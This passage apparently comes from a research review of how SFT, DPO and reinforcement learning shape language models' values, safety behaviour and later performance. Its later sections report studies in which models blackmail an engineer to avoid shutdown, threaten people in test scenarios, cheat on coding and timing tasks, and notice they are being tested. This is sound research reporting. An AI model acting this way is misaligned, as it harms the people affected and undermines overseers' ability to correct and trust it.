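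If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, this reduces to $\pi_w$, and the model only imitates the preferred answers. At the usual values of $\beta$, which are below 1, the model shifts further toward answers that are more common among the preferred answers than the rejected ones. Suppose one of two answers makes up 60% of the preferred answers and 40% of the rejected ones. A model that gave this answer half the time before training will give it 69% of the time after training at $\beta = 1$, and more than 99.9% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. This is an improvement only if the answer really is better.

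The quality of the preferred answers does limit the trained model when those answers stay fixed and the rejected answers always come from the current model. Pan and colleagues prove that in this case, for small $\beta$, DPO is approximately SFT on the preferred answers plus a KL penalty. In their test, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and plain SFT scored 35.8. Self-play fine-tuning builds its pairs in much the same way, so it can't fix bad demonstrations either.

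#### Better demonstrations before DPO

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared spending on demonstrations with spending on comparisons more directly. For about $40, they had DeepSeek-V3, then a leading model, answer 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the answers, then ran DPO on pairs ranked either by ArmoRM, a strong reward model, or by the trained model itself. They also tried DPO without the extra SFT, and SFT on answers from the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

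| Extra SFT | Judge for DPO | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No DPO | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| None | ArmoRM | 49.2 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 answers | No DPO | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 answers | ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 answers | The model itself | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini answers | No DPO | 28.7 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini answers | The model itself | 42.6 | 41.7 |

SFT on strong answers did slightly better than DPO alone, and the two together did much better than either. On AlpacaEval, DPO on the model's own comparisons added about 14 points after either kind of SFT, so the 25-point advantage from better demonstrations barely changed. On Arena-Hard, the two SFT models started nearly level, but DPO added 11.6 points to the model trained on better demonstrations and only 1.0 to the other. A likely reason is that a model trained on weaker answers is also worse at judging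 answers.

Shi and colleagues partly fixed this by improving the judge. When the model trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers could consult those answers while ranking its own, its Arena-Hard score after DPO rose from 41.7 to 58.3, almost equal to the 58.7 of the model that used DeepSeek-V3's answers for both training and ranking. On AlpacaEval, however, it reached only 44.4, compared with 73.1 for the DeepSeek-V3 model. GPT-4o-mini's answers are hardly poor demonstrations, and language models judged both benchmarks, so these results may not carry over to errors that people care about. Still, better comparisons can make up for weaker demonstrations on one benchmark and leave most of the difference in place on the other.

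## Values and safety behavior fixed by the demonstrations

In the models that researchers have followed through training, SFT largely determined what positions the models took on contested questions and how often they refused harmful requests, cheated on tasks or threatened people in test scenarios. The usual later stages changed this behavior little. Later training did change it when the comparisons or rewards targeted it, so the behavior seems to persist mainly because the usual later data don't target it.

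### Stances on contested questions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how models' positions on political and moral questions change during training. They started from the 8,100 prompts in PRISM, the dataset that contains the South African president question, and rephrased them as questions. After removing questions of fact, they kept 550, with 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. One is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

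At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Averaging these probabilities over all the answers on a topic gives three shares that add up to 1. Drift is the change in a share from the start of a training stage to its end. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o about 93% of the time.

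The team trained four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions answered by an older OpenAI model. People use both to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

Fine-tuning quickly changed the opinions the models expressed. When Llama-3-3B was trained on WildChat, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, the neutral share rose by only 0.01, while the supportive share rose by 0.15. These changes match the training data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat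 examples, 62% were refusals of the kind that GPT-3.5 often gave, rather than balanced answers.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference learning with PPO, DPO and SimPO on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. SimPO is a relative of DPO that uses no reference model and trains the preferred answer's average log-probability per token to exceed the rejected one's by a fixed margin. They describe the resulting drift as minimal, which fits some of the results but understates others. On UltraFeedback, DPO raised the supportive share by 0.01 on climate action and 0.02 on immigration. PPO raised it by 0.20 and 0.11, and SimPO by 0.27 and 0.18. SimPO's 0.27 rise on climate action is larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that SFT on Alpaca produced.

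### Pairs that differ in values

To find out why the drift was usually small, Bhatia and colleagues scored the stances of both answers in each preference pair. In most pairs the stances were nearly the same, and the answers tended to differ in length, tone or style. Such pairs give a reward model little signal for scoring one stance above another. When two answers have equal rewards, the closed-form solution keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$.

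The team then built pairs that did differ in values, using 9,453 prompts from the same two datasets. For each prompt, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. The supporting answer was always marked as preferred in one version of the data, and the opposing answer in the other. As in delta learning, the training signal comes from the difference between the two answers, but here they differ in values rather than quality. The table shows how much the share of the preferred stance changed for Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat.

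| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | support | -0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

Training on comparisons with DPO can overturn values learned from the demonstrations. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already has but shifts the model only partway toward stances it lacks. This conclusion fits the results for immigration but not for abortion, where the opposing share must have started at 0.10 or less and ended at 0.90 or more.

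They also conclude that PPO largely preserves the values learned in SFT because of its KL penalty, and that SimPO's fixed margin makes it cautious. The comparison can't establish either point, because DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two methods, so each of its updates could move the model much further. PPO's penalty was also weak. At the setting used, $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of one response over another by hundreds of millions if its reward were higher by 1. A sweep showed more drift at lower values of $\beta$, so the penalty had some effect, but small updates may have mattered more.

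PPO also did not always preserve the starting values. When training began from a model fine-tuned on Alpaca and the preference pairs favored opposition, PPO raised the share of opposing responses by 0.16 to 0.54, depending on the topic. It isn't clear which model these figures describe, because the paper reports identical changes for Llama and Qwen, and at least one set is presumably a mistake.

#### What β does in DPO

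Bhatia and colleagues describe $\beta$ in the usual way for PPO, with larger values holding the model closer to the reference. For DPO they describe the opposite, with larger values permitting stronger updates, and they report that a sweep confirmed this.

DPO's loss implies that a smaller $\beta$ requires more movement away from the reference, just as in PPO. For one pair, the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is how much the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have risen since the start of training. For the model to assign the preference a probability of 95%, $\beta\Delta$ has to reach about 3, so the log-odds have to rise by about 3 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 30 at $\beta = 0.1$.

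The reported sweep results could still be accurate for those runs. The gradient of this loss is proportional to $\beta$ at the start of training, so a small $\beta$ can make the first steps small, and a short run might end before the model has moved far. But common optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient and cancel most of this effect. This one result is therefore not enough reason to raise $\beta$ when using DPO to undo a value from the demonstrations.

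A simple explanation for DPO's partial shifts is that DPO multiplies odds. A twentyfold increase in odds takes a stance from 30% to 90%, but one at 2% only to 29%. Bhatia and colleagues instead argue that DPO's gradient is strongest when the reference model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. Like Cha and Cho's similar claim, this doesn't hold at the start of training.

### Gemini with and without the later stages

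Commercial models go through much more later training than these small models, including reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, published in June 2026 by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions of their base models that had been given only SFT on Gemini's own mixture of demonstrations.

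The tests covered a wide range of behavior:

- how often the models made the wrong choice in alignment dilemmas, and how often they noticed that they were in a test
- how often they answered harmful requests, and how often they refused harmless ones that only looked harmful
- how often they cheated when asked to speed up a program that a timing script would measure
- how often various behaviors appeared in responses to 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers

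The SFT-only and production models got "remarkably similar" results throughout. The team hadn't expected this, and concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. It warned against applying this conclusion to other model families or future versions of Gemini. It also noted that many of the behaviors flagged in the user prompts were probably false positives.

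Readers of the post pointed out other gaps. One suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, in which case a developer with better training would see a larger change. Another asked how the base models would score, since without that figure it is hard to tell how much of the behavior came from pretraining and how much from SFT. The result is best read as describing one company's training process, in which the later stages changed the measured behavior little after SFT.

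Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a trait that its reward ignores. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from an alignment research group, shows this for a model that chooses among a few possible behaviors. Suppose behaviors $a$ and $b$ both earn reward $r$, perhaps because they solve a task equally well in different moods. Under plain reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, their relative probability changes at the rate

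$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b} = (\pi_a - \pi_b)(r - \bar r)$$

where $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ are the current probabilities and $\bar r$ is the current average reward. While the model still fails sometimes, $r$ is above average, so whichever behavior is more common pulls further ahead. It gets more reinforcement only because the model samples it more.

For example, suppose SFT leaves a model that solves a task in manner $a$ 20% of the time and in manner $b$ 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Once reinforcement learning has reduced the failure rate to 1%, $a$ is about 14 times as common as $b$, up from twice as common. The KL-penalized optimum would have kept the ratio at two to one. Geodesic stresses that toy models don't prove that language models behave this way, but cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who used SFT to build models with a mixture of behaviors and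 found that reinforcement learning could produce a similar pattern.

### Removing a trait from the demonstrations

If SFT causes an unwanted trait, an obvious fix is to find the demonstrations that show it and delete them. A companion post of June 14, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that this often works surprisingly badly. It looks at three traits of Gemini models:

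- Date confusion: in their reasoning or answers, the models doubt that the year is really 2026. The test asks for summaries of 800 documents from that year.
- Blackmail: the models threaten someone in a contrived scenario where this would serve their goals.
- Negative emotion: the models express distress when a user keeps telling them they are wrong.

To find the source, the researchers held the prompts fixed and changed which model answered them. They drew 10,000 prompts at random from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show the traits. That data already included answers from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the researchers collected three more sets from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set.

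The trained model showed date confusion and blackmail when it learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but mostly didn't when it learned from Olmo's original answers. With answers from Kimi and GLM, the trained model's scores also tended to follow its teacher's. These comparisons used the same prompts and base model, so the difference must have come from the answers. Negative emotion, by contrast, hardly depended on the teacher, but it fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's SFT prompts to Olmo's.

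#### Dropping answers and replacing them

The next experiments narrowed down which answers mattered. The researchers guessed at subsets of the 10,000 prompts, based on whether the answer from Gemini or the one in Olmo's data had some feature:

| Feature of either answer | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Mentions that it might be in a simulation | 2,327 |
| Mentions a date | 734 |
| Plays a role | 540 |
| Refuses | 210 |
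| Refuses, on prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix | 89 |

For most subsets, they trained four models. One used Gemini's answers on the subset and Olmo's everywhere else, and one did the reverse. The other two each used a single source of answers and dropped the subset.

Date confusion depended on which model answered the 734 prompts with dates. Training on Gemini's answers to those prompts produced the trait even when all the other answers came from Olmo. Replacing them with Olmo's answers removed it, although Gemini had written the other 93% of the data. Dropping the prompts from the Gemini set, however, had almost no effect. The 540 role-playing prompts gave the same results for blackmail, which Google DeepMind suspects comes from a general readiness to play a role.

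Deleting an answer leaves the model with no example of what to do instead. When a prompt about a date is removed, the remaining Gemini answers still shape how the model handles dates, and the researchers say adjacent behavior "leaks in" to fill the gap. A replacement answer gives the model an example of treating the date normally. The researchers couldn't tell whether the leak comes from mild traces of the trait that the filter missed, or from the model inferring what kind of assistant would write the remaining answers and taking on the rest of that character. Iterative label refinement, which Ye and colleagues developed for mistaken demonstrations, also replaces bad answers instead of deleting them.

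Blackmail spread more easily than date confusion. Almost every subset of Gemini's answers raised the rate of blackmail, including its answers to the 89 refusal prompts, which make up less than 1% of the data. A developer reading the demonstrations would be unlikely to find every source of such a trait, because refusing a harmful request looks like good behavior.

The team calls these results preliminary, and the blackmail measurements were noisy. The team also guessed the subsets in advance, so it doesn't know which examples, or which of their properties, carry the traits. Olmo's failure to notice the opportunity for blackmail may be the only reason it doesn't blackmail. That would account for less of the behavior of Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's answers, which noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other versions of Flash but was also the least likely to take it when it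 did notice. The experiments show how a trait gets into an SFT model, but they don't test whether comparisons would remove it, because none of these students went through preference learning.

#### Where the teacher got its traits

Calling SFT the cause of a trait can be misleading, because a trait that a student learns by imitation may have started in the comparisons or rewards that trained its teacher, possibly at another company. The teacher in the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had been through every stage of training. DeepSeek R1, which wrote some of Olmo's answers, learned much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5, whose refusals made WildChat so neutral, had gone through RLHF.

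Reinforcement learning may matter a great deal for safety in the first model that acquires a behavior and then very little in the models that copy it. This weakens any conclusion from the Gemini comparison that reinforcement learning hardly matters for safety. Google DeepMind points out that once developers have given one teacher model a good behavior, perhaps through reinforcement learning, they can pass it on more easily through demonstrations. Faults can be passed on in the same way. When human contractors wrote the demonstrations, developers could inspect the contractors' instructions, but a teacher model's habits may have no written source.

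Preference data can also introduce a fault that the demonstrations didn't contain. *Probe based data attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies a harmful behavior that emerged in the OLMo 2 models during DPO. Nobody had planted the behavior, and the researchers could tell when it emerged because the developers had released the checkpoints from before and after that stage.

### Rewards that target safety

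The strongest evidence that later training can reshape safety behavior comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model turned these descriptions into realistic conversations, each with criteria for a good response, in 12 domains including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a user asks for a firmware update across 620 warehouse robots, mostly to make their lights look brighter for visiting VIPs, and a good response limits the risk to a few robots.

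The researchers then trained two models with reinforcement learning, from the same starting point and with the same amount of compute. The first was trained only on the company's standard mixture of tasks. For the second, they replaced 5% of that mixture with the new conversations and rewarded responses that met the criteria.

With that small change, the second model did better on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health tests that other people had designed for other purposes. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. In another run, where the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Given coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly, it avoided cheating 40% of the time, compared with 14% for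 the baseline.

A control run shows that the reward caused the improvement. The researchers kept the same added conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. On ten representative tests, the resulting model was not significantly better than the baseline, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits was significantly better on seven. The Gemini experiments similarly kept the prompts the same and found that the answers made the difference. Bhatia and colleagues also found with preference pairs that training on sensitive topics changes little unless the signal favors one kind of response over another.

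Part of the gain came from caution, as the model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%. Its refusals in everyday chats also rose, from 1.5% to 2.7%. But on prompts that neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also did better on 14 of the 16 tests that used real user data, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points, so the gains didn't come only from recognizing artificial test questions.

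Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the improvement would last. Prompting the models to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the new model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. The new model also held up better against further training on harmful medical advice. However, that test compared it with a model that had not had this reinforcement learning at all, so standard reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

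These results don't contradict the Gemini comparison, because Google DeepMind measured what its existing later stages had changed, while OpenAI tested what a later stage designed for the purpose could change. The OpenAI study also doesn't show whether preference learning can remove a fault learned from demonstrations. Its reward came from written criteria rather than human comparisons, and the researchers did not plant a fault during SFT and then try to remove it.

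### Which demonstrations carry over to new situations

SFT can also fail to establish the right behavior even when every demonstration shows it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with Claude 4 models that would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats and had no examples of the model acting on its own with tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about AI systems that turn on people.

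To reduce misbehavior, Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like the test, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined to do wrong. Averaged over three tests, the rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the responses with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse. The researchers think that the preference model, much like Claude, was poor at recognizing good behavior in such settings, so the comparisons had the same gap as the demonstrations.

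Changing the explanations in the responses did help. The researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect human decisions, and deleted them before training. With these instructions, the model still declined in its responses but also discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1%. Two sets of demonstrations with the same decisions therefore produced quite different models.

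The most efficient dataset was very different from the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, with no tools and no threat to the model itself. Three million tokens of this data reduced misbehavior about as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

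Training on advice also carried over better to other situations, and the model trained on it scored best on a broad audit for misaligned behavior. Anthropic included scenarios like those in the test in the production training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not in that of Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Demonstrations aimed at one known fault can therefore keep a test from detecting it without fixing the broader problem.

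Most of these experiments used SFT because it is quick to run, but Kutasov and colleagues say that the same prompts have similar effects in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. To check whether early gains last, they ran the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness on four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had extra training on documents about the constitution. The better-prepared versions kept their advantage. Adding tool descriptions to the reinforcement learning prompts gave a further small improvement, even though the tasks never required the tools. The researchers caution that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and with their own company's tests, and that they don't fully understand why the methods work.

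#### Documents before demonstrations

The same study also trained base models on documents before any demonstrations. A large set of texts about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), also working with Anthropic, found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. Demonstrations show what to do in particular cases, but a model's earlier training affects which general rule it learns from them, so demonstrations alone do not fully determine its values.

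Researchers disagree about how long the effect of such documents lasts. Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems shifts a model's behavior in the same direction, and that later training weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested documents from that project on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems make good choices, another on the same number in which they make bad ones, and a third on neither set. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

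The copies still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but showed no consistent difference on more realistic chats and tasks with tools. The amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than which documents the model had read. Scores on all but one of the chat tests improved as this training continued, although its rewards had nothing to do with safety.

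This is evidence against the idea that later training always leaves early influences in place, though it concerns documents rather than demonstrations. Differences in training might explain why Anthropic's result conflicts with it. Anthropic's documents described one particular assistant, its reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, and some of its models were also trained on demonstrations of that behavior between the documents and the reinforcement learning. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens of a single kind of story may have been too little, or that the documents may have come too late in training.

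## Why a better fine-tuned model can end up worse after reinforcement learning

Developers with several SFT models usually start reinforcement learning from the one with the best test scores. In experiments on mathematics and code, this has sometimes produced a worse final model than starting from a lower-scoring one. The usual explanation is that SFT can raise a model's score while making its answers less varied, and reinforcement learning needs variety because it works by comparing different answers to the same prompt. Nearly all of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and only a few experiments concern human preferences.

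### How SFT narrows a model's answers

SFT can reduce the variety of a model's answers because most datasets contain only one or a few answers per prompt, and developers often train on them several times. The loss on those prompts keeps falling until the model gives the demonstrated answer a probability close to 1. Demonstrations that all share one method or format can narrow the model in much the same way, even without repetition. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, call this narrowing mode collapse, meaning that the model concentrates too heavily on particular patterns of response. SFT wouldn't reduce variety if the demonstrations for each prompt were as varied as the model's own answers, since the loss is lowest when the model matches the demonstrators.

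The standard measure of variety is entropy. For the next token it is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17.

A model whose answers vary less can still score higher. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a test, while another always gives the same answer to a given problem and is right on 30% of the problems. The second model has higher accuracy. Researchers compare such models with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

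| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Groups of eight answers that differ in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 10% of the time on every problem | 10% | 99.9% | 57% |
| Always right on 30% of problems, never on the rest | 30% | 30% | 0% |

The second model scores three times as high, but sampling it again never produces a better answer, so reinforcement learning would have nothing better to reinforce.

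### Groups without a learning signal

GRPO samples a group of $g$ answers to each prompt and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the group's average reward. Most versions also divide this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all eight answers are wrong, then the average is 0 and so is every advantage. The same happens when all eight are right. In both cases the model learns nothing from that prompt.

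If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of such an uninformative group is

$$(1-p)^g + p^g$$

For groups of eight and a small $p$, the second term is negligible, so half of the groups are uninformative when $(1-p)^8 = 1/2$, or $p = 1 - 2^{-1/8} \approx 0.083$. With a success rate below about 8.3%, more than half of all groups are entirely wrong, and at 2% the share is 85%. Aphale and Liu (2026) derived this threshold in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* and calculated it for other group sizes. It is 15.9% for groups of 4, 4.2% for 16 and 2.1% for 32. Doubling the number of samples therefore only about halves the success rate GRPO needs.

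The threshold is optimistic because it is based on equal success rates across prompts. A model that solves every problem 18.7% of the time gets no signal from 19% of its groups. A model that solves half of the problems 37.4% of the time and never solves the rest has the same average, but it gets no signal from 51% of its groups. Narrowing pushes the success rate on each problem toward 0 or 1, so it can remove the signal while the average stays level or rises.

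The problem is less visible with PPO, because a group of wrong answers can still produce an update if the critic predicted a higher reward. But PPO can't reinforce a right answer that the model never samples, so the coverage problem remains.

### Scores before and after reinforcement learning

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, by Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), is the largest study of how SFT scores relate to final results. They used over a million GPU-hours to train hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then GRPO. They started from Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, and scored each model by its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. They set the KL penalty to zero, so SFT could affect the result only through the model GRPO started from.

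When SFT repeated the same demonstrations, Mistral's score after SFT kept improving for up to four passes, but its score after GRPO stopped improving after two. In a comparison on Llama, SFT on more varied, unrepeated examples scored about 5 points lower on one benchmark than SFT on repeated examples, but about 6 points higher after GRPO. Some repetition did help, since two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them for the same SFT compute, both before and after GRPO.

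SFT scores were also misleading when the team trained on only the shortest solutions. They rose faster than with randomly chosen solutions, but the final scores after GRPO were significantly lower. Short solutions are closer to what the model already writes, so it learns them easily, but Kang and colleagues suggest that it gains less of the reasoning ability that GRPO could build on. They point out that many popular methods for selecting demonstrations favor such easy or uniform examples.

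Across the Llama models, a straight-line fit between scores before and after GRPO had an $R^2$ of 0.43, so the SFT score accounted for 43% of the variation in final scores. Models with higher SFT scores usually scored higher after GRPO too, but the SFT score is not reliable for choosing between two particular models.

A smaller improvement from reinforcement learning is evidence of harm only if the final score also falls. *EvoLM* (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples for between 1 and 32 passes. Accuracy on the kinds of problem in the training data leveled off at around 8 passes, accuracy on other kinds peaked at 2 to 4 and then fell, and the gain from later reinforcement learning shrank. But that gain also shrank when the model learned from more distinct examples in a single pass, because a better starting model has less left to gain.

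#### When SFT lowered the final result

SFT raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base substantially, but after GRPO most of the fine-tuned versions did worse than the base model trained with GRPO alone. Whether SFT hurt the final result depended on the demonstrations. SFT on the longest solutions improved it, and a mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest gave the best Qwen3 model in the study.

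Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of their main statistical analysis, because its final scores were so similar whatever SFT it had received.

### Overtraining in two families of code models

To examine the mechanism more closely, Aphale and Liu fine-tuned two base models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 5,000 programming problems with solutions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They saved checkpoints after different numbers of passes through the data, then trained each one for 400 steps of GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty, rewarding an answer only if it passed every test. The table shows averages over three runs.

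| Base model and passes of SFT | Entropy after SFT | pass@1 after SFT | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen, 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen, 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek, 1.0 | 0.399 | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek, 1.9 | 0.274 | 38.3% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek, 5.8 | 0.185 | 41.3% | 88.8% |

For Qwen, reinforcement learning reversed the ranking, and the best SFT model gave the worst result in every run. The DeepSeek checkpoints all improved slightly and ended close together, in the same order of pass@10 as before. Aphale and Liu attribute the difference to the threshold, because DeepSeek's success rate was always at least four times the 8.3% that groups of eight require. Entropy alone can't explain the difference, since the most heavily trained DeepSeek model had lower entropy than the least trained Qwen model. But the two base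 models also differ in size and training, so two families aren't enough to establish that the threshold is the reason.

The size of the effect on Qwen is uncertain too. The table's last column shows the best result from several quick evaluations, with 20 answers to each of 40 problems. In a more thorough evaluation, with 128 answers per problem, the final pass@10 was 59.7% after one pass of SFT and 55.3% after 5.8 passes, a difference of 4 points instead of 32. On that measure, GRPO made every Qwen checkpoint worse, and the checkpoint with 1.9 passes did best, at 64.3%.

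The missing signal explains only part of the decline. The most heavily trained Qwen model started GRPO above the threshold, but in one run its success rate fell to 8.5% by step 50 and 2.0% by step 200. An uninformative group leaves the model unchanged, so a lack of signal can explain why a model stops improving but can't easily explain why it gets worse. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum in the optimizer and weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters toward zero, degraded the model further. Yet the model later recovered some of its lost performance, which a completely frozen model couldn't do.

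Aphale and Liu tried two fixes on the overtrained Qwen model, in one run each, and neither worked. A KL penalty of 0.01 lowered the model's best pass@10 from 52.7% to 46.1%, and also hurt the lightly trained model. Label smoothing, which changes SFT so that every token in the vocabulary keeps a little probability, produced an SFT model with a pass@1 of 60%, but pass@10 never exceeded 21.4% in later evaluations. The initial pass@1 was far above the threshold, so something other than uninformative groups must have caused the drop. Aphale and Liu think the extra probability went to tokens that don't lead to anything useful.

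### Predicting which model will improve

Running GRPO on every candidate SFT model takes a lot of compute, so Kang and colleagues propose two measurements of an SFT model for predicting its performance after GRPO.

- Loss on held-out demonstrations: when SFT goes on too long, this loss starts to rise even while accuracy is still improving, and models with a high loss gained less from GRPO.
- Pass@64: GRPO mostly makes the model more reliable at problems that it can already solve sometimes, so the share of problems that it can solve in 64 attempts indicates how far accuracy might rise.

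They compared these with the SFT score by measuring how well each one ranked the candidates by final result. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order was exactly right.

| Candidates differ in | Model | SFT score (pass@1) | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
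| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | n/a | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-12B | 0.70 | n/a | 0.98 |

The loss does not apply in the lower rows because models trained on different data have no common set of held-out demonstrations. The figures are impressive, but the first two rows rest on only 16 Llama and 10 Mistral candidates. Qwen3 was left out, so nobody knows whether these measurements would have predicted that SFT would lower its final result.

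Later work has found limits to both predictors. In Aphale and Liu's Qwen models, pass@64 after SFT stayed between 89.7% and 93.2% however long SFT had lasted, so it couldn't be used to tell which checkpoint would fail. Entropy was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.69 with the GRPO result, but Aphale and Liu measured it only at the first token of the answer. SFT pass@1 had a slightly stronger correlation in the opposite direction, at −0.75. When checkpoints differ only in the amount of SFT, any measure that changes steadily with training will look like a predictor.

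Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, varied the SFT loss function instead of the data. On logic puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 32.5% after SFT with a loss applied only to tokens to which it assigned low probability, and 10.0% after ordinary SFT. After GRPO the order reversed, with 38.8% for the model trained with the modified loss and 42.5% for the one trained with ordinary SFT. They also report that pass@k at large $k$ doesn't always predict the ranking after reinforcement learning. That evidence is weak because their table gives the smaller Qwen3 model a lower pass@128 than pass@8 after ordinary SFT, and more attempts shouldn't solve fewer puzzles.

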